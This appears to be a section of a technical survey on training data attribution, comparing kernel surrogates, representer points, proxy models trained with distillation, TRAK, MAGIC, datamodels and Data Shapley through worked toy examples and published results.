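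2. Choose a kernel from outside the target model, such as the inner product of vectors from an embedding endpoint. Compute K, the 2,000 × 2,000 table of similarities between candidates.
3. Send each candidate to the target model, read the probability of "positive" and convert it into a logit. Call the list of logits **f**.
4. Choose half the squared error as the loss, pick a small λ and solve (K + 2λnI)α = **f** for the weights α, where I is the identity matrix. This is kernel ridge regression, and an ordinary laptop can solve it in seconds.
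5. Query the target model on fresh reviews and compare its logits with the surrogate's. If they agree well enough, multiply each candidate's weight by its similarity to the test review and rank the results.

The recipe needs the model's numerical outputs, but not the training loss, the model's weights or the labels. A user who receives only text would need 200,000 queries to estimate every candidate's probability from 100 repetitions per candidate. A small λ can magnify the noise in these estimates, because the surrogate then fits the errors more closely.

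### P and Q without their loss

The two-example model above shows that this procedure can get the contributions wrong. P has feature 1 and Q has feature 2, the model outputs 1 and 2 for them, and the output to explain is 1. If the training loss was half the squared error, P and Q contributed 0.5 each. If it was the absolute error, P contributed 1/3 and Q contributed 2/3.

In this example, the outsider has an unrealistically good kernel, the product of the model's true features. The surrogate multiplies the feature by a weight v, and fitting it with half the squared error gives v = 2.5/(2.5 + 2λ). With λ = 0.01, v is 0.992, so the surrogate falls short by 0.0079 on P and 0.0159 on Q. Dividing these shortfalls by 2λn = 0.04 gives importance weights of 0.198 and 0.397. As λ approaches zero, the weights approach 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying these limits by the similarities of 1 and 2 gives contributions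 of 0.2 and 0.8.

These add up to 1, and in the limit the surrogate matches the target model on every possible input. Yet the split agrees with neither of the two losses and is not a compromise between them. As shown earlier, any convex loss that is lowest at the label and treats both examples alike would give P at least 1/3, so none could have produced 0.2.

The calculation never used the labels, so the surrogate doesn't reflect the model's errors on P and Q. P's error was twice Q's, which is why P's importance weight was at least as large as Q's under every loss considered above. The surrogate falls short of the model's output on each example in proportion to the feature, and the feature counts again in the similarity, so each contribution is proportional to the feature squared. Among all pairs of weights that reproduce the model, 0.2 and 0.4 have the smallest sum of squares. That is a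 reasonable way to choose a pair, but it is unrelated to how the model was trained. A different fitting loss would lead to a different pair. For example, with a quarter of the fourth power as the loss, the contributions approach 0.06 and 0.94.

The argument for surrogates therefore shows only that the surrogate's contributions add up to the target model's output, which is also true of many other splits. Any of these splits may be enough for a user who only wants to describe the model's behaviour by comparison with familiar examples, but a user who wants to know which examples the model learned from has no reason to prefer 0.2 and 0.8 over any other split.

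An outside kernel adds a further choice. Suppose an embedding model gives every input a similarity of 1 to itself, gives the test input the same embedding as P, and gives P and Q a similarity of 0.5. As λ approaches zero, the weights approach 0 for P and 2 for Q. The surrogate's output for the test input is still correct, at 0 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1, but Q now gets all the credit, even though P is the example whose embedding matches the test input's.

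### Explanations that change with λ

With the true feature as the kernel, λ changed the size of the contributions but not their ratio of 1 to 4. With the outside kernel it changes both:

| λ | Contribution of P | Contribution of Q | Surrogate's output | P's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 46% |

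Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found the same problem in a real network. They refitted the last layer of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with four values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.1, and listed the top three training images for one CIFAR-10 test image. The list for the smallest λ shared no images with the other three. They argue that it is hard to tell whether such explanations describe the original model or the modified one.

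Other attribution methods are also sensitive to their settings. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) compared popular methods across datasets and models and concluded that users need a practical way to choose these settings. It proposes a way to choose the regularisation term in influence functions without retraining. Someone explaining a surrogate can measure how closely it fits for each λ, but that isn't enough to choose one. In the table, raising λ from a tiny value to 0.01 hardly changes the fit but already gives P a share it didn't have.

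Sui and colleagues also object that the explanations repeat across test images. For four different test images that the network put in the same class, the refit returned the same three training images in the same order. This happens when the test images have nearly the same last-layer features, because the ranking then depends almost entirely on the training examples' weights and features.

The repetition may not be an error. Trained networks tend to give all members of a class similar last-layer features, which is known as neural collapse. If the four images have nearly the same features in the final layer, an accurate explanation of that layer should treat them alike, and any differences between them lie in earlier layers. An outside kernel might give four different explanations, but the variation would come from the embedding model.

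### RPS-LJE and the return of the loss

Sui and colleagues proposed a replacement, RPS-LJE, that decomposes the original final layer without adding a penalty. It assumes that training ended close to a stationary point of the loss. From the trained weights w, it takes one small step in the direction that increases the loss, to nearby weights w*. It then works out how to get back, using the gradients gᵢ and the Hessian H at w*:

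w ≈ w* − (1/n) Σ H⁻¹gᵢ.

This is a sum over training examples, so multiplying it by the test input's features splits the input's logit into one term per example. There is no λ to choose, only a step size, which matters little. The top three training images for a test image stayed the same over a twentyfold range of step sizes. Test images in the same class also received different explanations.

RPS-LJE was only slightly better than the refit for finding wrong labels. Sui and colleagues repeated the label-checking test of Yeh and colleagues on several datasets, with 20 to 30% of the labels flipped. After checking 40% of the CIFAR-10 images of horses and cars, they had found about 60 more wrong labels with RPS-LJE than with the refit, or 3% of all the wrong labels. On film reviews the gain was about 35 labels, or 1%.

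The formula also contains less information about individual examples than it appears to. Every example gets an equal share of w*, and because w* is close to w, these equal shares add up to nearly the whole logit. The ranking comes from the terms H⁻¹gᵢ, which largely cancel when summed.

RPS-LJE again requires the training loss, which an outsider doesn't know. Each gᵢ is a gradient of that loss and requires the example's label, and H contains the loss's second derivatives. Sui and colleagues assume that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex in the final layer's weights, but the absolute error for P and Q does not satisfy this assumption. The method also needs last-layer features. RPS-LJE explains the original model because it uses the information about training that the surrogate leaves out.

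### How well a surrogate must fit

The recipe needs a surrogate that fits well on fresh inputs, but it is easy to overestimate how good the fit is. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) criticises the Pearson correlation, the measure that Yeh and colleagues used. Suppose a classifier gives half the test inputs probabilities near 0 and the other half probabilities near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. If a surrogate put every input in the right group but ordered the inputs within each group at random, the Pearson correlation would still be 0.998. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of inputs, would be only about 0.5. In the CIFAR-10 check, most points lay at the two ends of the scale, so a correlation near 1 is weak evidence that the surrogate captures finer differences.

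Engel and colleagues measured Kendall's τ for surrogates built on a version of the neural tangent kernel, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 over eight combinations of network and dataset. Surrogates built on last-layer features did worse. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, τ was 0.78 with the kernel and 0.63 with last-layer features. For BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, the values were 0.81 and 0.52.

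An outsider can't build these surrogates, because the kernel requires the network's gradients. Engel and colleagues also fitted them to the training labels instead of the network's outputs. Computing the kernel took 389 hours for the ResNet and 1,200 hours for BERT. Compressing the gradients with random projections cut this to about 1.1 hours for the ResNet and 22 minutes for BERT. *ExPLAIND* (2025) extends kernel decompositions to models trained with AdamW, but it needs the loss gradients along the whole training path.

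The fresh inputs must also cover the behaviour the user wants to explain. In another experiment, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as a single class. The network learned to assign that class to images with the square. On ordinary test images, the surrogate built on last-layer features was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the network. On images with the square, the gap was 81 points. Tests on ordinary images alone would not have revealed that the surrogate failed to reproduce the planted behaviour.

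Finding the poisoned training images was just as hard with that kernel. Engel and colleagues flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. With last-layer features, under 2% of the flagged images were actually poisoned, while there were almost no mistakes with the neural tangent kernel.

### Deletion tests

The best evidence for surrogates comes from removing training examples and retraining. The deletion experiment of Tsai and colleagues, described earlier, also covered the surrogate derivative. The table sets it beside derivatives of the training loss at the finished model (the target derivative) and summed over training (tracking), and gives the average rise in the prediction score after deletion:

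| Dataset | Surrogate derivative | Target derivative | Tracking | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.88 | 2.41 | 3.52 | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.27 | 2.81 | 3.26 | 0.14 |
| Toxic comments | Not computed | 1.10 | 2.08 | 0.15 |
| News articles | Not computed | 1.88 | 2.56 | 0.19 |

On images, the surrogate derivative did far better than random removal and produced about four fifths of the rise that the target derivative did. Tsai and colleagues describe the two derivatives as performing similarly. This result is more encouraging than P and Q would suggest. One likely reason is that the scores depend heavily on the kernel, since an example can't have a large negative score for a test image unless its similarity to that image is also large.

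But this test used the target model's own neural tangent kernel, so it doesn't cover someone who has access only to the model's outputs. Last-layer features, which are closer to what an outsider might imitate, gave mixed results. Combined with the surrogate derivative, as in the refit of Yeh and colleagues, they scored 2.51 on digits and 1.65 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.37 on toxic comments, hardly better than random removal.

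Tsai and colleagues also tried a kernel from the same network before training, which gives some idea of what happens when the kernel contains nothing the model learned. With tracking weights, it kept 90% of the trained kernel's rise on digits but only 41% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on toxic comments. An embedding model, which has learned something about its inputs, might do better or worse. None of these experiments combined an outside kernel with the surrogate derivative, which is the version an outsider would have to use.

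If the developer discloses the loss, an outsider with the labelled training examples can calculate the target derivative from the target model's outputs, without fitting a surrogate. For P and Q, this derivative gives the right ratio of contributions under each training loss, provided the kernel is the true one.

### Fitting the labels instead

Training the surrogate on the training labels could recover some of the missing information. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) replaces a network's final layer with a support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes by the widest margin. Its weights are a weighted sum of training examples, most with a coefficient of zero, so each explanation involves only a small part of the training set. The method was up to 4.1 million times faster than the original influence functions, and up to 11,000 times faster than their most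 efficient approximation.

This choice of loss has a theoretical basis. For several kinds of model, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and some networks converge to a support vector machine under certain conditions. If a target model met those conditions, an outsider might be able to explain its predictions without knowing exactly which loss the developer had used. This is perhaps the best argument that the unknown loss need not matter, but it applies only to losses and training runs that tend towards the widest margin. The method also needs last-layer features and labels.

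Yeh and colleagues and Sui and colleagues found representer points useful for detecting wrong labels, but in tests by Yolcu and colleagues they did about as well as random ordering, which scores 0.5. Representer points scored 0.50 on handwritten digits and 0.53 on CIFAR-10, while influence functions scored 0.99 and 0.91. A possible but unconfirmed explanation is that Yeh and colleagues trained on the labels in their own test, so a wrong label affected the importance weight directly. A layer refitted to a model's outputs has no such signal.

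The surrogate's design also affects how many examples seem to matter. Yolcu and colleagues favour sparse explanations, partly because earlier work with retrained models found that few examples influence any one prediction. Engel and colleagues never saw a few examples dominate, and they warn that showing only the top few images may mislead. Their kernel rescales every similarity, which they think spreads credit more evenly, while a support vector machine concentrates it. A user who has only the surrogate can't tell which pattern reflects the target model's training.

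The penalty also affects the explanation. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives decompositions for models with other penalties. With an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, the similarity multiplies each feature's product by the absolute value of that feature's weight. In the film review classifier, whose weights were 1 and −0.5, the similarities of 6 and 2 would become 6 and 1. With the nuclear norm, a penalty common in recommender systems, the same model has two valid decompositions, one based on similar users and one on similar items. The importance weight still contains the loss derivative in each case.

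The versions differ in what they require:

| Method | Loss | Access to the target model | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression with an outside kernel | User's choice | Outputs | No |
| Last-layer refit | User's choice | Outputs and last-layer features | No |
| Surrogate derivative with the neural tangent kernel | User's choice | Outputs and their gradients | No |
| Neural tangent kernel surrogate of Engel and colleagues | User's choice | Gradients of outputs | Yes |
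| Support vector machine of Yolcu and colleagues | Margin-based | Last-layer features | Yes |
| Target derivative with an outside kernel | Training loss | Outputs | Yes |
| RPS-LJE | Training loss | Last-layer features and weights | Yes |

### Kernel surrogates for the training process

Recent papers also use "kernel surrogate" in a different sense. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) fits a surrogate that predicts a model's loss on a test task from a list of ones and zeros marking which tasks the model was trained on. Two lists are similar if they include mostly the same tasks. The surrogate is again fitted by kernel ridge regression, but each example in the fit is a whole training run.

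A kernel surrogate can capture interactions between tasks that a linear surrogate misses. Suppose the test loss is 0.5 after training on either of two tasks alone, but 1 after training on both or neither. A linear surrogate fitted to all four cases gives both tasks a score of zero, although removing one task from the pair would halve the loss. In experiments that included arithmetic, language models and simulated robots, scores from kernel surrogates had a 25% higher correlation with the actual effects of leaving tasks out than scores from linear surrogates and influence functions.

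*Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to training examples with several parts, such as an image and its caption. Its surrogate predicts the test loss based on which parts of the training examples remain, and a part's score is the difference between the predicted losses with and without it. The score can therefore depend on which other examples are present.

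These surrogates learn from the observed effects of changing the training data, so they can resolve questions that P and Q left open. But collecting those observations requires retraining the model on many subsets. Zhang, Duan and Zhang avoid most of the retraining by estimating its results from the model's gradients, with an average error of 0.4 to 2.4% across four types of task. Their method again requires access to the weights.

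## Training a proxy model on the same data

An outsider who has the training data can train a new network on it and explain that network instead. Unlike a surrogate, this proxy model learns from the labelled examples themselves, so it can make some of the same mistakes as the target model. The outsider also has its weights, gradients and loss, and so can run any attribution method on it in full. The results describe the target model only if attributions depend mainly on the data and training procedure rather than a particular set of weights.

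### Attribution as a property of the recipe

There is a good argument that scores computed on a proxy model also apply to the original. A removal score compares a model with one retrained without some example, and retraining normally starts from new random weights, so the score describes the training recipe (data, architecture, loss and optimiser) rather than a single trained model. Park and colleagues point out that two runs of the same recipe can behave quite differently if their random seeds differ, and that the training data by definition cannot explain this difference. TRAK therefore averages over several models. If the scores describe the recipe, an outsider should be able to compute them from a model they trained themselves, provided they used the same recipe.

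*ModelDiff* (2022) uses a similar idea to compare learning algorithms. It fits a datamodel, which scores each training example, for each algorithm on the same training set. Because the scores refer to the same examples, they are comparable even between models with nothing else in common, such as a neural network and a decision tree, which has no last-layer features. For the same reason, an outsider can apply a proxy's scores to a target model. But the method is designed to find differences between algorithms, and if the outsider guesses the wrong training recipe, the proxy's scores will reflect those differences.

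### How to build one

Zhang and colleagues propose roughly this procedure:

1. Obtain the target model's training data, including the labels.
2. Guess the architecture, the loss and settings such as the learning rate. A technical report may give some of these.
3. Train the proxy on the data.
4. If the target model returns probabilities, optionally add a term to the loss that rewards the proxy for matching them.
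5. Run a gradient-based attribution method on the proxy and use its scores to explain the target model's prediction.

Step 4 is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The student is the proxy and the teacher is the target model. The combined loss is

α × T² × KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × supervised loss.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The temperature T divides all the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. For the film review classifier, T = 2 would halve the logit of 1.5 and lower the probability of "positive" from 0.82 to 0.68. With many classes, a higher temperature makes differences among the unlikely ones easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues used T = 2 throughout, with α = 0.99 for images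 and 0.9 for music and text, so the labels had little weight. A user can compute the softened probabilities from the ordinary ones, but this requires the full distribution, and some interfaces return only the 20 most likely tokens.

For step 5 they used TRAK. It takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the weights for each example, and multiplies it by a random matrix to compress it to, say, 512 numbers. It then treats these numbers as the features of a logistic regression, for which statisticians have a standard formula for the effect of leaving out one example. In simplified form, the score of training example i is

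φₜᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ),

where φₜ and φᵢ are the compressed gradients for the test input and the training example, Φ stacks the gradients of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Finally, TRAK averages both factors over models trained on random subsets of the data and shrinks the scores towards zero, which removes the small ones.

This is again a kernel multiplied by an importance weight. The factor 1 − pᵢ is the size of the log loss's derivative, so this version of TRAK assumes the log loss. Park and colleagues note that the method can be adapted to other losses that are convex in the model's output. Someone who runs TRAK on a proxy knows which factor to use because they chose the proxy's loss.

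### What the proxies recovered

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three target models: a ResNet-9 that tells cats from dogs, a Music Transformer that composes piano music, and GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Each had about 5,000 training examples. They retrained each target model on 50 random halves of its training set and measured how well the proxies' scores predicted the outputs of the retrained targets. The LDS in this table is therefore measured against the target, not the proxy:

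| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS, labels only | LDS, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| | ResNet-9, wider | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| | ResNet-9, narrower | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| | ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
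| | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| | Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 6 layers | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

A proxy can be much smaller than its target. TinyResNet, with 1.5% of the target's parameters, achieved about two thirds of the LDS of a proxy with the target's architecture. The MLP, which lacks the convolutions that image networks use to detect local patterns, achieved only a sixth, even though it had almost three times as many parameters as TinyResNet.

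Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution is feasible for an outsider who knows the architecture family, even if they have to guess the details. The ResNet-18 result makes me doubt this.

ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as the target, yet it did worse than a plain convolutional network with about a fortieth of its parameters. Someone who knew only that the target was "a ResNet" could easily have picked it. Part of the gap may come from training, since every image model was trained for 20 epochs regardless of size. Extra size also hurt in the music experiment, where adding three layers hurt far more than removing three.

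The GPT-2 test was easier than the task an outsider would face. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned downloaded pre-trained models, so the scores cover only the fine-tuning data. The GPT-2 proxy also started from the same public weights as its target.

TRAK was also tested on models that had not been trained on the data. With GPT-2 that had not been fine-tuned, it got an LDS of 0.18, slightly above the 0.16 it got with the fine-tuned version in the same comparison. It beat chance even with image classifiers that had random weights. A random two-class network gives most labels a probability near 0.5, so 1 − pᵢ is nearly the same for every example, and the useful information must come from the gradients. These results support the view that attributions depend largely on the data and architecture. They also mean that a respectable LDS does not prove that the scores reflect what the target model learned.

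### Closer outputs, similar attributions

Distillation is the only step that uses the target model's outputs, and it made almost no difference. Across the 15 proxies in the table, it raised the LDS for eight, lowered it for six and left it unchanged for one. The average gain was 0.003 and the largest was 0.029.

Zhang and colleagues kept only distilled proxies whose outputs on the test set had moved closer to the target's, so failed imitation doesn't explain this. An outsider can't count on distillation to bring a proxy's outputs closer. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared distilled students with control networks, including some that learned from a teacher that gave every class the same probability. Distillation could make a student more similar to its teacher, but the gain was often marginal and varied between datasets.

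Zhang and colleagues suggest that two models can have similar decision boundaries and still have very different gradients. Suppose one model adds up two features with weights 1 and 0, while another has only the first feature, with a weight of 1, so their outputs agree on every input. Now take a test input with features (1, 3) and two training examples with features (1, 0) and (1, 3), and measure similarity by the dot product of the output gradients. In the first model, the gradient is the whole feature list, so the training examples' similarities to the test input are 1 and 10. In the second, the gradient is the first feature alone, so both similarities are 1. Gradients depend on how the outputs would change if the weights did, and only the first model has a weight that would let it learn to use the second feature.

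Agreement on outputs is therefore a poor way to choose a proxy, though it is the only comparison an outsider can make. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) found something similar for a different problem, tracing an AI agent's actions to their sources. Two small Granite models reproduced the agent's actions much less well than a copy of the agent's own model did, but with the paper's proposed method they ranked the correct sources higher than the copy did.

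### Small proxies for large models

Developers have long used small models to predict how data will affect large ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training language models of different sizes, up to 760 million parameters, on each of ten datasets. Datasets that produced high or low losses in the largest models generally did the same in models with 57 million parameters, which were trained with 1/175 of the computing power. With 1/370 of the computing power, the pattern still matched closely on four of six tests but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

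A proxy could be informative about a task without being good at it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still tracked those of the large model. For explaining a single prediction, it also matters whether the losses match on individual questions. They did for the great majority of HellaSwag questions, but the match was weaker for SQuAD questions.

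Khaddaj and colleagues tested proxies for attribution by running TRAK on image classifiers of different widths. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the LDS against the largest model fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with proxies 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the proxies were smaller still. But these proxies were scaled-down versions of a known recipe, which a developer trying to save computing power would have and an outsider usually wouldn't.

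Results across model families are weaker. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on the same examples of bad advice and scored each example's influence. For car advice, most rank correlations between different models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative. Scores from two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

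They then checked the scores by retraining. An OLMo model fine-tuned on bad career advice gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples, according to OLMo's own scores, cut this to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Scores from other models generally produced a smaller gap between the two removals. Proxies from the same family had no clear advantage, which fits poorly with the advice to match the architecture family. But all three families are transformers, so they may differ less than a ResNet and an MLP do.

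*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used a ranking from OLMo2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to choose which training examples to rewrite for three other models. The choices remained effective for larger models and other model families. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking.

### Guessing the rest of the recipe

Zhang and colleagues varied the depth, width and type of their proxies, but an outsider also has to guess the training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight change in the learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better. They trained a small GPT-2 model on a web-text dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at the lower learning rate, and the deduplicated version gave better results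 at the higher one.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the test loss by roughly −ηa + η²c/2, where a measures how well the training gradient aligns with the test gradient and c measures curvature. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 20, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 4. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B does (0.009 versus 0.0078), but at η = 0.05, B lowers it more (0.035 versus 0.025).

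Wang and colleagues recommend training proxies with a tiny learning rate, which made rankings of 23 datasets agree closely between small and large models. But they wanted to find the dataset that would do best after careful tuning, while an outsider wants to know how the data affected the model at the learning rate the developer used. The study also compared whole datasets, and rankings of single examples may be more or less sensitive to the learning rate.

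The loss is also a major guess, and P and Q, the two training examples from earlier, show how a wrong one can distort the explanation. Suppose the developer used the absolute error, so that P contributed 1/3 and Q contributed 2/3. An outsider who has both examples and their labels trains a proxy with half the squared error and tries several penalties. With λ = 0.5, the proxy learns a weight of 1 and matches the target model on every input. Its decomposition gives P and Q 0.5 each. This is slightly further from the truth than the surrogate's 0.2 and 0.8, even though the proxy used the labels, and it doesn't show that Q contributed more than P. The proxy's removal scores are both zero, while the target's are −0.25 and 0.33. Distillation can't correct these errors because the outputs already match.

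No study appears to have tested how much this matters in real networks by training proxies with several different losses and comparing their attributions. Zhang and colleagues always used the standard supervised loss for the task, and Khaddaj and colleagues varied only the scale. The distillation column in the table is the closest to such a test. It is mildly encouraging, because distillation changes the proxy's training loss considerably but barely changed the LDS. However, TRAK still used the factor 1 − pᵢ, as if the proxy had learned from the labels alone, and the distilled proxies were imitating targets trained with the usual loss. A direct test would train the target with, say, squared error and the proxies with cross-entropy.

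Work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, has varied the loss only in the attribution step. According to *Concept-TRAK* (2025), attribution for these models is highly sensitive to the loss used to compute the gradients. The training loss compares the noise that the model predicts with the noise actually added. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced D-TRAK, which replaces this loss with the squared length of the predicted noise alone. The paper calls such choices theoretically unjustified, yet D-TRAK consistently beat TRAK on the LDS. *Concept-TRAK* attributes the improvement to less random variation in the gradients. So the true training loss does not always give the best estimates, at least with approximate methods. These experiments do not show what happens when the proxy itself is trained with the wrong loss.

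Cross-entropy is a sensible guess for the loss used to train an ordinary classifier or pre-train a language model. The reward and sampled answers used in reinforcement learning are much harder to guess, and a proxy trained without that stage would leave out its effects.

### A recipe is not a checkpoint

Even an outsider who guessed the developer's training procedure perfectly would not have the developer's actual model. Zhang and colleagues caution that the LDS tests only the training procedure.

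In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split an attribution method's expected squared error into two parts. The reducible part is the squared gap between the method's prediction and the average output over training runs. The irreducible part is the variance of the output across those runs. Suppose that retraining the review classifier without review A gives logits of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 under three equally likely seeds. The best prediction from the data alone is 0.9, which still leaves a mean squared error of about 0.11.

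The order of the data is one source of this variance. *f-INE* (2025) shows that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all give inconsistent scores when only the order changes. In one comparison, the same example got a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Even an outsider who knows every example in the training set will rarely know the order in which they were used.

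Ilyas and Engstrom remove the variance by fixing the starting weights and the data order, so that a given dataset always produces the same model. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to calculate how a tiny change in each example's weight would affect the final output. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. Its accuracy falls as more data are removed, and each test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once.

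An outsider could run MAGIC on a proxy and get almost exact scores for that proxy. Averaging the scores over proxies trained with different seeds would give an almost exact average for the recipe, if the outsider guessed the recipe correctly. Neither method would recover the scores for the target's own training run. Paulo and colleagues measured correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds, which gives a rough idea of how much scores can differ between two runs of the same recipe.

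One response is to explain the spread of possible models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, try to predict how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. Some examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. Someone with 20 proxies could report that removing a review flips the prediction in 14 of them. That result would describe the training recipe rather than a single model, and it may be enough for a data provider who wants to know what their examples are generally worth.

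A proxy model won't satisfy a user who wants to know about the one model that made the decision. For people who have only the finished model, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes measuring how sensitive that model is to each training example. Its standard for this measurement is to train the same model further and see what changes, with adjustments and averaging to deal with the side effects of extra training. This requires a way to train the target model itself.

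## Changing the training data and watching the outputs

One can test whether a training example influenced a prediction by changing the training data, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. This doesn't require knowing the loss, because the training code applies it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat the learning algorithm as a black box that takes in a dataset and returns a predictor.

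An experiment can also settle questions that queries cannot, such as which loss the developer used to train the small model on P and Q. Suppose the developer retrains the model without P, changing nothing else, and the output for the test input rises from 1 to 1.25. If the loss had been half the squared error, the output would have stayed at 1, so the developer must have used a different loss.

### Leave-one-out, datamodels and Data Shapley

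Leave-one-out retraining gives the removal scores described earlier, but it requires one extra training run per example. The scores can be misleading when examples overlap, and one example's effect can be smaller than the variation between two runs on the same data. Ghorbani and Zou mislabelled some examples in three datasets and looked for them among the examples with the lowest scores. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but for a spam filter and a small image network it did about as well as checking examples at random.

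In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) learn more from each training run by removing many examples at once. They train models on random subsets, then fit a regression that predicts a model's output on one test input from a list of ones and zeros marking which examples were in its training subset. The fitted function is the datamodel, and its weights are the attribution scores.

Suppose the film review classifier trains on each of the six possible pairs of reviews A to D. Four of these logits appeared in the LDS example earlier:

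| Training subset | A | B | C | D | Logit after retraining | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B, D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Least squares gives weights of 1.0 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.1 for D, so the prediction for A and C together is 1.8. The leftover errors of 0.1 arise because the reviews' effects don't quite add up. Every subset here has two reviews, so adding 0.5 to each weight and subtracting 1 from the total would leave every prediction unchanged. Only the differences between weights are therefore meaningful, and B's weight of 0.1 doesn't show that B raised the logit.

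Each training example adds an unknown weight, so real datamodels need many more runs. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the data. Each network took 17 seconds to train, for a total of about 1,400 GPU-hours, but the same networks can be used for every test image. The datamodels' predictions for new subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs of retrained models. The datamodels also identified training images that a prediction depended on. For half the test images, removing fewer than 200 of these training images, or mislabelling just 35, was enough to make the classifier wrong. *DsDm* (2024) notes that, with enough retrained models, the regression converges to the true linear weights.

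Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou's method, handles overlap differently. Suppose the training examples are added one at a time, and the model is retrained after each addition. Each example gets credit for the change it causes when added, and its value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the earlier case of two copies of review A, the logit might be 0 without training and 1 after training on either copy or both. Both leave-one-out scores would then be 0. In Data Shapley, whichever copy is added first would get a credit of 1 and the other would get 0, so each would have a value of 0.5.

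Ghorbani and Zou prove that, up to a constant factor, no other valuation has three properties:

- An example that never changes the result gets zero.
- Two examples that always contribute equally get the same value.
- Values for separate test inputs add up to the value for all of them together.

The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the training data, and the number of subsets of CIFAR-10 has more than 15,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore average over a random sample of orders of the training examples, and stop partway through each order once adding examples hardly changes performance. Even so, a single order through CIFAR-10 could take up to 50,000 training runs.

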